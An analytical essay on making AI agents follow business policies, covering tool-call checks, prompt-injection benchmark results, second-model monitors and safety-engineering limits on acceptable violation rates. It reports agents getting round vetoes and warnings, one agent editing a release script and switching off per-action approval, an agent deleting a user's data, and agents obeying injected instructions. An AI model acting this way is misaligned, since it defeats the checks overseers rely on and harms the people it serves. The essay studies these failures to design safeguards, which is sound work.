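For example, the airline rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a check on the tool that changes flights. When the agent calls the tool, the software looks up the cabin class. If it is basic economy, the software refuses the call and returns the policy sentence so that the agent can try something else. The software takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so it ignores any claim by the agent that the customer has agreed. Each decision takes a few microseconds and doesn't use a language model.

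The third step was essential. In one case, the language model read an instruction to identify the customer first as a ban on using any tool until the agent had done so. That would have blocked the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. Structural faults appeared in 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for an online shop. When Yu and colleagues switched off the checks in a separate run, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

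A perfectly enforced rule can also misstate the policy it came from. A telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The system turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, the only time the policy allowed it. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in trials that the agent had passed without the guard.

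### What the checks prevented

Yu and colleagues tested the checks on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with an agent built on a small open model, Gemma 4 26B. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. If they had used the rules that the software was enforcing, the guarded agent's violation rate would have been close to zero by construction.

| Setting | Changes made | Violations | Violation rate | 95% interval |
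|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no checks | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 61.2–71.0% |
| Airline, with checks | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 0.9–7.3% |
| Retail, no checks | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 27.2–34.5% |
| Retail, with checks | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.1–9.2% |

The denominator is the number of database changes the agent attempted, excluding those the checks refused. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because the trials repeat the same tasks.

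In the airline setting the guarded agent made only a third as many changes, which could explain why it committed fewer violations. Its task success still rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent, though that increase could be due to chance. The share of trials that succeeded without any violation rose from 32.4 to 47.6 per cent, too large an increase to be due to chance. In retail, where the agent was almost as active as before, task success was roughly unchanged, at 50.2 per cent compared with 52.4.

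Much of the improvement depends on whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes announced together. The policies require explicit confirmation before any change but are unclear on this point. The main figures are calculated as if it does not. If it does, the unguarded rates fall to 36.8 per cent for the airline and 13.6 per cent for retail, and the guarded rates are 2.6 and 5.3 per cent. The checks still help, but in retail they then prevent about three violations in five instead of more than three in four.

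The remaining violations were concentrated in a few clauses. All three in the airline setting involved the same clause about baggage charges. In retail, 21 of the 40 involved two clauses for which the system had produced no rule, and another 14 involved the confirmation rule, mostly because the check did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. An agent may break the rule every time it meets such a gap, so a shop with many address changes would probably have a violation rate above 6.9 per cent.

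The same airline checks also reduced the violation rate of an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, from 86.9 per cent (359 of 413 changes) to 7.1 per cent (2 of 28). The second rate is based on only 28 changes, so its interval is wide, from 2.0 to 22.6 per cent.

### What the checks cost

Stricter rules can stop an agent from doing its job. Yu and colleagues measured this with AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It comes without policies, so they wrote a page of rules for each of its four settings. A central rule in all four is that the agent may pay someone, send a message or share something only if the user has named the recipient. In banking, the agent may also pay payees already in the account's history.

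| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with checks | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office files, email and calendar | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance, but in Slack the agent became nearly useless. Someone who asks an agent to summarise the article that Bob posted and send it to the team does not give the article's address. The agent has to find it in a message, where an attacker would also put a malicious link, and the rule treats both links the same way. Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of check makes an agent only slightly less useful when users name the target themselves, but much less useful when the agent's job is to act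 on what it reads.

The zero for banking covers 288 trials. In 122 of them, the agent tried to send money to the attacker or set the attacker's password, and the checks stopped it. In eight others, the agent followed the injected instruction in a garbled form and paid someone already in the account's history. The policy allowed these payments and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks, but the account holder had not asked for them and would have lost money.

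### Rules that a program cannot check

NOMOS checks tool calls, so it cannot enforce rules about what an agent may tell a customer. Four of the five successful attacks in the travel setting only required the agent to recommend a particular hotel, so there was no action to block. NOMOS also cannot enforce some rules about actions. For example, the airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer confirms it. NOMOS can detect a "yes", but not whether the list was complete. The rules about manner in Nepal and colleagues' career study, such as not being "overly agreeable", would be even harder to enforce.

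Testers can use a second language model for such rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives one the whole conversation and a checklist for each tool, and has it approve or block every change the agent proposes. With this safeguard, all three agents in the airline comparison passed every trial of all 24 tasks involving forbidden changes. There is still an upper bound of 12 per cent on the share of such tasks that an agent would fail at least once in four attempts.

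A check on proposed changes comes too late for some procedures. In telecoms support, an agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and verify the result without changing anything itself. PolicyGuard made almost no difference there, with GPT-5.4's pass^4 rising from 19 to 20 per cent. *PolicyGuide*, by the same team, therefore turns the policy into a flow chart and follows the agent through it:

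1. Before the agent replies to each customer message, a second model works out which steps are complete. It accepts facts about the account only if a tool result confirms them.
2. It finds the first step that is still missing and sends the agent an instruction to do it.
3. Ordinary software records the position in the flow chart, so the second model does not have to remember it.
4. If the agent attempts a change too early, the software removes the command and asks the second model for new guidance.

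This raised pass^4 from 19 to 61 per cent in telecoms and from 46 to 62 per cent in the airline setting. In retail it rose only from 60 to 61 per cent, which could be chance. When the researchers put the flow chart in the agent's own instructions and removed the second model, GPT-5.4 got no better at completing permitted changes in any of the three settings.

*PolicyGuide* was also tested against customers who lied about their eligibility, in 20 airline tasks with four trials each. The customers obtained a forbidden change in 20.0 per cent of trials without a safeguard, 12.5 per cent with PolicyGuard and 8.7 per cent with *PolicyGuide*. These rates correspond to roughly 16, 10 and 7 successes in 80 trials, too few to rank the two safeguards with confidence.

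By design, after the software removes one premature command, it lets further commands through until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the guidance and tries again will succeed. If the second model fails to respond, the agent continues without it. The second model costs about $0.40 per conversation, and the researchers advise against making it the only control on high-stakes actions.

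### Should companies enforce rules instead of measuring compliance?

These results suggest an objection to measuring failure rates at all. If software can reject every unapproved refund, a company should build that check instead of running thousands of trials to find out how often the agent would have paid one. Similarly, after its agent deleted Lemkin's data, Replit separated development databases from live ones instead of estimating how often the agent ignored a freeze.

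The objection is right for a rule like the one on refunds, because the condition is precise, the payment tool can look up the approval, and every refund passes through that tool. The violation rate of an agent running without the check might show that the check is urgent, but a company that can build it cheaply should do so whatever the rate is.

The argument is less convincing for a whole policy. Yu and colleagues' deterministic checks applied to every call of the tools they covered, yet 2.6 per cent of airline changes and 6.9 per cent of retail changes still broke a rule. The researchers found the clauses missing from the checks by running the agent and grading it against an independent set of handwritten rules. They could have closed a known gap with another check and no further statistics, but they had to measure to find it. The handwritten rules also had gaps. An audit of 160 changes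 found three retail violations that they had missed, under two clauses that they covered badly. If a clause is missing from both the checks and the grading rules, violations of it don't affect the measured rate.

A company also has to find out which permitted actions its checks block. The airline check on basic economy fares refused every attempt to change the flight booking, including cabin upgrades on the same flights, which the policy allows. A violation rate alone would not show these mistaken refusals. In Slack, perfect enforcement removed most of the agent's usefulness.

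Finally, an agent may try to get round a check. OpenAI's coding agent has a check called Auto-review, in which a second model can veto risky commands. In OpenAI's trials, which started just after a veto, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get round the veto 5 per cent of the time, mostly by issuing a similar command. In 0.3 per cent of trials, it exploited a flaw in how Auto-review had been set up. Astra never did either. When the obstacle was instead an ordinary warning or "access denied" message, Astra looked for a way round it in 19 per cent of trials and Sol in 64 per cent, though most of these cases were low-stakes.

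In two of the flagged cases from the coding simulation, Astra weakened a safeguard to complete a task. In one, a safeguard allowed only the main version of a program to go live, but the user asked for an urgent release from another version, so Astra edited the release script to permit an exception. In the other, a user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing tests, and Astra switched off per-action approval in the accounts that the helper would use. If an agent can edit a check, that check is only another rule that the agent may or may not follow. A shop should therefore put its refund check in the payment system, where the agent cannot change it, and use most of its trials to test the rules that no program can check.

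## What violation rate is acceptable

The argument's last premise is that some violation rate is acceptable for a given action, so a company can compare it with the measured rate and decide whether to let an agent act alone. The company can't get the acceptable rate from trials, because it depends on how often the rule applies, what a violation costs and how much loss the company will accept.

### From a tolerable loss to a rate

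If a rule applies N times a year, an agent with violation rate v breaks it v × N times on average. If each violation costs L, the expected loss is v × N × L. Setting this equal to the tolerable loss T and solving for v gives

acceptable rate = T / (N × L)

Suppose a large retailer receives 100,000 unapproved refund requests a year, loses $200 on each one its agent wrongly pays, and tolerates $10,000 a year in these losses. Its limit is a violation rate of $10,000 / (100,000 × $200), or 1 in 2,000. Suppose another company's agent has 1,000 chances a year to delete vital data, and the owners tolerate one deletion per century. That is 0.01 deletions a year, so the limit is 0.01 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

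| | Refunds | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities per year | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Tolerated per year | $10,000, or 50 wrongful refunds | 0.01 losses |
| Acceptable violation rate | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Clean trials needed to show it | about 6,000 | about 300,000 |

The retailer could realistically run its test. The other company would need five times as many trials as the 60,000 that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, with no violations and preferably with a different scenario in each trial.

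The formula limits the average loss, so an agent whose violation rate is exactly at the retailer's limit would cost more than $10,000 in almost half of all years. To stay within $10,000 in 95 per cent of years, the retailer would need a rate of about 1 in 2,500, assuming violations are independent. If they cluster, losses in a bad year could be much higher.

A company should also compare the limit with the upper bound from its trials, not the observed rate. If the retailer found five violations in 20,000 trials, the observed rate would be 1 in 4,000, which is half the limit. But the upper bound would be about 1 in 1,900, slightly above the limit, so the trials would not show that the agent meets it.

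The acceptable rate also depends on whose losses count. One deletion of vital data per century may seem tolerable to each of 1,000 companies that use the same agent, but together they would have about ten a year. The agent's developer, or an insurer that covers all the companies, might want a much lower rate than any single company does.

### When it is worth asking a person

Instead of letting the agent act alone, a company can have it ask for approval. This is worthwhile when the expected loss from one unsupervised action exceeds the cost of asking:

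v × L > cost of asking

Suppose each question takes a minute of an employee's time, which costs 50 cents. At the retailer's limit of 1 violation in 2,000 requests, the expected loss per request is $200 / 2,000, or 10 cents. Asking about every request would cost $50,000 a year and prevent at most $10,000 of losses. Asking would save money only if the agent's violation rate rose above 1 in 400.

The retailer can also use the formula to decide which refunds to ask about. At a violation rate of 1 in 2,000, a question pays for itself if the refund is larger than 50 cents × 2,000, or $1,000. The agent could then handle smaller refunds alone and ask about larger ones. The retailer should measure the rate for large refunds separately, though, because fraudsters would try hardest to get those.

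For deletions, by contrast, an agent that meets the limit of 1 in 100,000 still has an expected loss of $10 per opportunity if the data is worth $1 million. That is twenty times the cost of a question. Asking stops being worthwhile only below a rate of 1 in 2 million, which would take about 6 million clean trials to show, so no realistic test could justify leaving out the question. An agent can meet its acceptable rate and still be worth supervising, because that rate depends on how much loss the owners will tolerate, not on the price of a question.

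These calculations assume that the person catches every violation. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, assumes that an industrial plant operator responding to a hazard in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to 1 in 100, but no lower. If the person approving deletions misses 1 violation in 10, a question that costs 50 cents prevents $9 of expected loss instead of $10, so it is still worth asking.

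1 in 10 may be optimistic for someone who approves requests all day. If an agent proposes one wrongful deletion for every 999 proper ones, the approver has good reason to expect each request to be fine. Asking for approval only in large or unusual cases saves money and may also lead the approver to check each request more carefully.

### Integrity levels

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants have to set limits of this kind too. They usually follow the standard IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, gives the permitted failure rates:

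| Level | Failures per demand, if demands come less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

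People often misquote these bands. For example, Rabanser and colleagues put SIL 4 at a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which is the band's lower edge rather than its upper one.

The standard's hourly column applies to the agent because it has 1,000 opportunities a year. Its deletion limit of 1 in 100,000 per opportunity therefore allows one loss per century, or about 1.1 per million hours, which is only SIL 1. A vendor could easily use the wrong column and advertise "SIL 4 reliability" for an agent that failed once in 100,000 opportunities, which would overstate its reliability by three levels.

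Each safety integrity level (SIL) sets requirements for hardware, software and working procedures as well as a maximum failure rate, and these requirements get stricter at higher levels. They are needed because, as Lundteigen explains, calculated failure rates leave out some kinds of failure and depend on uncertain data and assumptions. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate, although many railway signalling systems meet it.

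A rule in the companion standard for process plants (IEC, 2003) would settle the deletion case without any trials. Engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system causes fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they built it to the safety standard. Under the same rule, they could not assume that a deletion agent by itself would cause only one loss per century, however good its test results. Separate protection would have to provide the remaining factor of nine. The same edition lets engineers select some general-purpose controllers for SIL 2 based on their past record, but only if, among other conditions, the system does not use artificial intelligence.

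### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

Aviation ties the permitted failure rate to the severity of the result. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft manufacturers, gives these upper limits:

| Worst effect of the failure | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
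| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The scale works like the formula for the acceptable rate, with each step up in severity tightening the limit a hundredfold. The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde, and British regulators reached it through rough assumptions:

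1. In the 1960s there was about one severe accident per million flight hours.
2. About a tenth of these came from faults in aircraft systems, so the target for such accidents became 1 in 10 million.
3. An aircraft was assumed to have at most 100 system failures that could cause a catastrophe. Dividing the target equally among them gave each 1 in a billion.

The same method makes the deletion limit much stricter. Suppose the owners' limit of one loss per century covers every cause, including fire and theft, and they allow agents a tenth of it. If an agent could lose the data in ten different ways, with 1,000 opportunities a year for each, the limit for each would be 1 in 10 million. A company that sets a limit for each rule without adding them up may tolerate far more loss than it intended.

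The FAA does not treat a low calculated probability as sufficient either. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability below 1 in a billion does not satisfy the rule. The guidance also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it to occur. A wrong command from a language model is a single failure, and nobody could call it implausible after an agent deleted Lemkin's database. By this standard, an agent that can destroy a company's only copy of its data with one command is badly designed, whatever its violation rate.

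### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and mostly sets no numerical limit. A court defined the idea in 1949, in a case against the National Coal Board. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

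HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* illustrates this with two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not be. Between these extremes, a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents, and the excess can be larger when the risk is greater. Inspectors usually compare precautions with recognised good practice instead of doing a calculation. For new technologies, which may have no established good practice, they weigh the risk against the sacrifice.

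This principle can require more than the acceptable-rate formula. Suppose the retailer's agent meets its limit, and a check in the payment system would cost $3,000 a year and prevent $9,900 of wrongful refunds. Under the formula, the retailer has no reason to install the check, because it has already decided to tolerate $10,000. Under ALARP, it would have to. The law applies to health and safety rather than to shops' losses, but the reasoning is sound for any violation that harms someone other than the company.

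ALARP does not require standards to rise with every new invention. HSE accepts that upgrading old equipment to the latest standard may not be reasonably practicable, and that a few firms' unusually strict precautions do not bind everyone else. A company would therefore have to consider each new model with a lower violation rate, but could keep its current one only if the cost of switching was grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented.

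### How a check relaxes the limit

A higher violation rate is acceptable when a separate safeguard is in place. If an external check stops 99 per cent of the agent's attempted wrongful deletions, the agent can attempt one per 1,000 opportunities and the company will still lose its data only once per century. The number of clean trials needed drops from about 300,000 to about 3,000.

This calculation assumes that whatever misleads the agent leaves the check unaffected. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of the agent's violations also defeat the check, for example because both rely on the same forged approval. The check stops 99 per cent of the rest. The share that gets through is

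0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

and the agent's limit is 0.00001 / 0.109, or about 1 in 11,000. The shared weakness has used up most of the benefit. Perfecting the check would hardly help, because even if it stopped every one of the other violations, the limit would relax only to 1 in 10,000. The company would do better to look for what the two have in common.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The formula for two redundant devices in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) has separate terms for independent and shared failures, with the shared fraction written as β (beta). Leaving out repair times, the probability that both devices fail is roughly

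((1 − β) × p)² + β × p

where p is the probability that one of them fails. With p at 1 in 100 and β at zero, the pair fails 1 time in 10,000. With β at 10 per cent, it fails about 1 time in 930, and nearly all of those failures are shared ones.

A second language model could easily share the agent's weaknesses, especially if it comes from the same developer or reads the same documents. HSE recommends that protective systems differ in technology, manufacturer or software, and that engineers separate them physically. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which inspects Britain's nuclear sites, goes further in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). It says that if a plant needs several different systems for one of its most important safety functions and one of them runs on a computer, another should not. For an agent, the closest equivalent would be a backup on an unplugged disk.

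ONR also limits how much protection a company may claim from software. Its inspectors should not accept a claimed failure probability much below 3 in 10 without a robust justification. Even with the best justification that current techniques allow, the limit for a single system is 1 in 10,000, the same as in the older British guidelines. Several low-grade systems together should not count for more than about a tenfold reduction in risk, so companies cannot get round the limit by stacking weak safeguards. If a deployer used three inexpensive monitors that each miss 1 violation in 10, multiplying their miss rates would give a thousandfold reduction, but ONR would want proof that the monitors don't all miss the same violations.

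### Requirements by degree of autonomy

The table applies the same calculation to different ways of supervising the deletion agent. The person misses 1 violation in 10, and the check misses 1 in 100.

| Arrangement | Violations that get through | Acceptable violation rate for the agent | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| A person approves every deletion | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
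| A check screens every deletion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Check and person, independent of each other | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Check and person, with 10% of violations defeating both | 10.1% | 1 in 10,100 | 30,000 |

A company that can run only a few thousand tests therefore cannot justify full autonomy here, but it could justify an agent whose work goes through a good independent check. Relying on the fourth row is risky because, as the last row shows, a person who approves whatever the check has passed without looking at the underlying documents adds almost nothing.

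The acceptable violation rate is also higher when an action can be undone, because each violation causes a smaller loss. If the company can restore deleted data from a backup for $5,000, it loses 200 times less than $1 million. For the same tolerable loss in dollars, the acceptable rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500.

In March 2026, Rabanser and four colleagues proposed requirements of this kind to the US government in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. They distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, from automation, in which nobody does. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works without review. For autonomous work where a failure could damage critical infrastructure or cause a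 catastrophe, they expect agents to need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliability, and they wrote that no agent was close.

That range corresponds to failure rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, but the proposal does not specify whether the denominator is tasks, actions or opportunities. At 1,000 uses a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one failure a year on average, while 1 in 100,000 means one a century. The difference is too large for a company to choose a figure from the range without doing its own calculation.

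The researchers also doubt that steady progress will soon close the gap, because the last few failures are the hardest to eliminate. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions on difficult office tasks was 6.8 per cent without a confirmation policy, less than a fifth of its predecessor's. Reaching 1 in 100,000 on the same tasks would take a further 6,800-fold reduction, or about five more improvements as large as Astra's over its predecessor.

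Princeton University researchers recommended that companies set separate thresholds for each use, retest regularly because a model update can make an agent less reliable, and report incidents as airlines do. They also asked the US standards agency, NIST, to match its reliability guidance to the setting, much as integrity levels match requirements to consequences. They wrote that the field then had no agreed way to measure an agent's reliability beyond accuracy. Any official limit would first need such a measure.

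### Comparing agents with people

A company replacing staff with an agent may reasonably ask how often the staff broke the rule. Human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering, estimates such rates. In one of its best-known methods, THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), analysts break a job into steps and assign each an error probability. In another, HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), they start from a typical error probability for the kind of task and multiply it by factors for conditions that make errors more likely, such as time pressure or an unfamiliar situation. For example, if a clerk normally makes a mistake 1 time in 1,000 and being rushed makes it ten times as likely, the estimate for a rushed clerk is 1 in 100.

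These methods show why there is no single human error rate to compare an agent with. HSE's figure of 1 in 10 is for an operator who has to take the correct action when a hazard arises, which may happen rarely and leave little time to respond. A clerk handling a routine refund request has a calmer and more familiar job. If a vendor's agent wrongly pays 5 per cent of unapproved refunds, the vendor therefore can't use HSE's figure to claim that the agent is twice as reliable as a person.

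A fair comparison gives the person and the agent the same requests, information and tools, and counts violations per opportunity at the same point in the process. Suppose a retailer's clerks wrongly approve 1 refund in 500, but a supervisor catches half of these before any money leaves, so the rate to beat is 1 in 1,000. An agent that works without a supervisor and wrongly approves 1 in 2,000 would halve that rate. Comparing the agent with the clerks alone would make it look four times as good.

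An agent with a lower violation rate than people can still do more harm if it handles more cases. If instant refunds increase unapproved requests from 100,000 to 500,000 a year, an agent that wrongly pays 1 in 2,000 will make 250 wrongful payments, whereas the clerks and their supervisor made 100.

Clerks also make different mistakes, so a fraudster who deceives one may not deceive the next, whereas every copy of an agent is likely to have the same weakness. A company can partly allow for this by comparing clerks and agents on their worst plausible month as well as their average rate.

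### Three positions

Some rules seem too important for any violation rate to be acceptable. One can argue that the people harmed by a leak of medical records never agreed to bear that risk, and that a company can't meaningfully put a price on it. Testing is also limited, and the acceptable rate for the most serious violations may be too low for any trials to confirm. If so, a company that announces a limit of 1 in 10 million can't check whether its agent meets it.

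A literal zero violation rate is unattainable for any agent that can perform the action. HSE likewise says that the only way to eliminate a workplace risk entirely is to stop the activity. The FAA's rule against single failures turns the demand for zero into a requirement engineers can meet without making any component perfect. Applied to agents, the rule would mean that a model's compliance must never be the only safeguard against a catastrophe.

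In a cost-benefit approach, a company counts both violations and precautions as costs and chooses the combination with the lowest total. This gives clear answers for refunds, where the company knows the amounts and can repay anyone it has harmed. It also exposes wasteful caution, such as spending $50,000 on questions to save $10,000. It is less reliable when the company saves the money and someone else suffers the loss, or when nobody can estimate the loss within a factor of ten. ALARP's bias towards safety compensates for part of this, since it requires a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it appears to be worth.

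Others would accept an agent if it breaks a rule no more often than a competent person would. People already live with the human rate, so nobody has to put a value on the harm. A stricter standard could even do harm by ruling out agents that are better than the staff they would replace. The argument works only if the agent replaces a person, with similar supervision and a similar number of cases. It provides no benchmark for work that no person did before, such as reading every employee's email overnight and acting on it.

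The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because each suits a different kind of action. For small losses that are easy to repay, the cost-benefit calculation is enough. When an agent takes over human work and a mistake would hurt someone else, the human failure rate is a sensible minimum requirement, and cheap further precautions are still worth taking. For an irreversible catastrophe, the ban on single failures should take priority over any calculation. The fifth premise is therefore true of the refund agent but only partly true of the deletion agent, where a measured rate can help a company decide how strong the other safeguards must be but cannot justify leaving them out.

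### Would a published limit do harm?

A published limit of 1 in 2,000 determines whether a company may deploy an agent, but readers might mistake it for permission to issue 50 wrongful refunds a year. Aviation regulators had a similar worry, and the FAA states that its probabilities are not goals for the accident rate. Even when violations stay within the limit, the company still owes each affected customer a correction and should look for the cause. The agent's instructions should leave out the limit and still say "never issue a refund without approval", because an agent told that a few violations are acceptable might treat its next violation as one of them.

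A more serious objection is that companies will find ways to meet the limit without making the agent safer. They could count actions instead of opportunities, test only easy requests, or keep testing until they get a long enough clean run. They could also average over different rules. Suppose an agent can take 100 kinds of action and breaks a rule once a year. Even if every violation is a deletion, the average is one violation per century for each kind of action, which would seem to satisfy the owners of the vital data. ONR forbids this averaging for the control systems of nuclear plants, on the grounds that 99 rare failures cannot make up for one frequent one, and requires a separate justification for each action. It allows averaging only when engineers add up the risk from actions with equally serious consequences and equal protection.

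Companies can prevent most of this gaming by fixing the denominator, the scenarios and the stopping rule before testing starts. For safety software, ONR also expects a team independent of the supplier to check the finished product and assess how the supplier tested it. An independent tester with secret scenarios would make it much harder to tune an agent to the test. Gaming would still be possible, but a company without a published limit can also look at its results and then decide they are good enough, and nobody outside could tell.

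A violation rate also doesn't distinguish deliberate violations from mistakes. An agent adds one violation to the count if it misreads a date, and also if it states in its reasoning that an approval is missing and then goes ahead anyway. The two should count equally if the only question is how much money the retailer lost last year, but the difference matters for predicting what will happen next, especially whether a check will work.

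Suppose a fifth of the deletion agent's violations are deliberate in this sense, and in half of those the agent gets round the check, for instance by editing it. That is 10 per cent of all its violations. If the check stops 99 per cent of the rest, the agent's limit tightens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11,000, the same result as with the forged approvals. Testers should therefore report deliberate violations separately as well as in the total.
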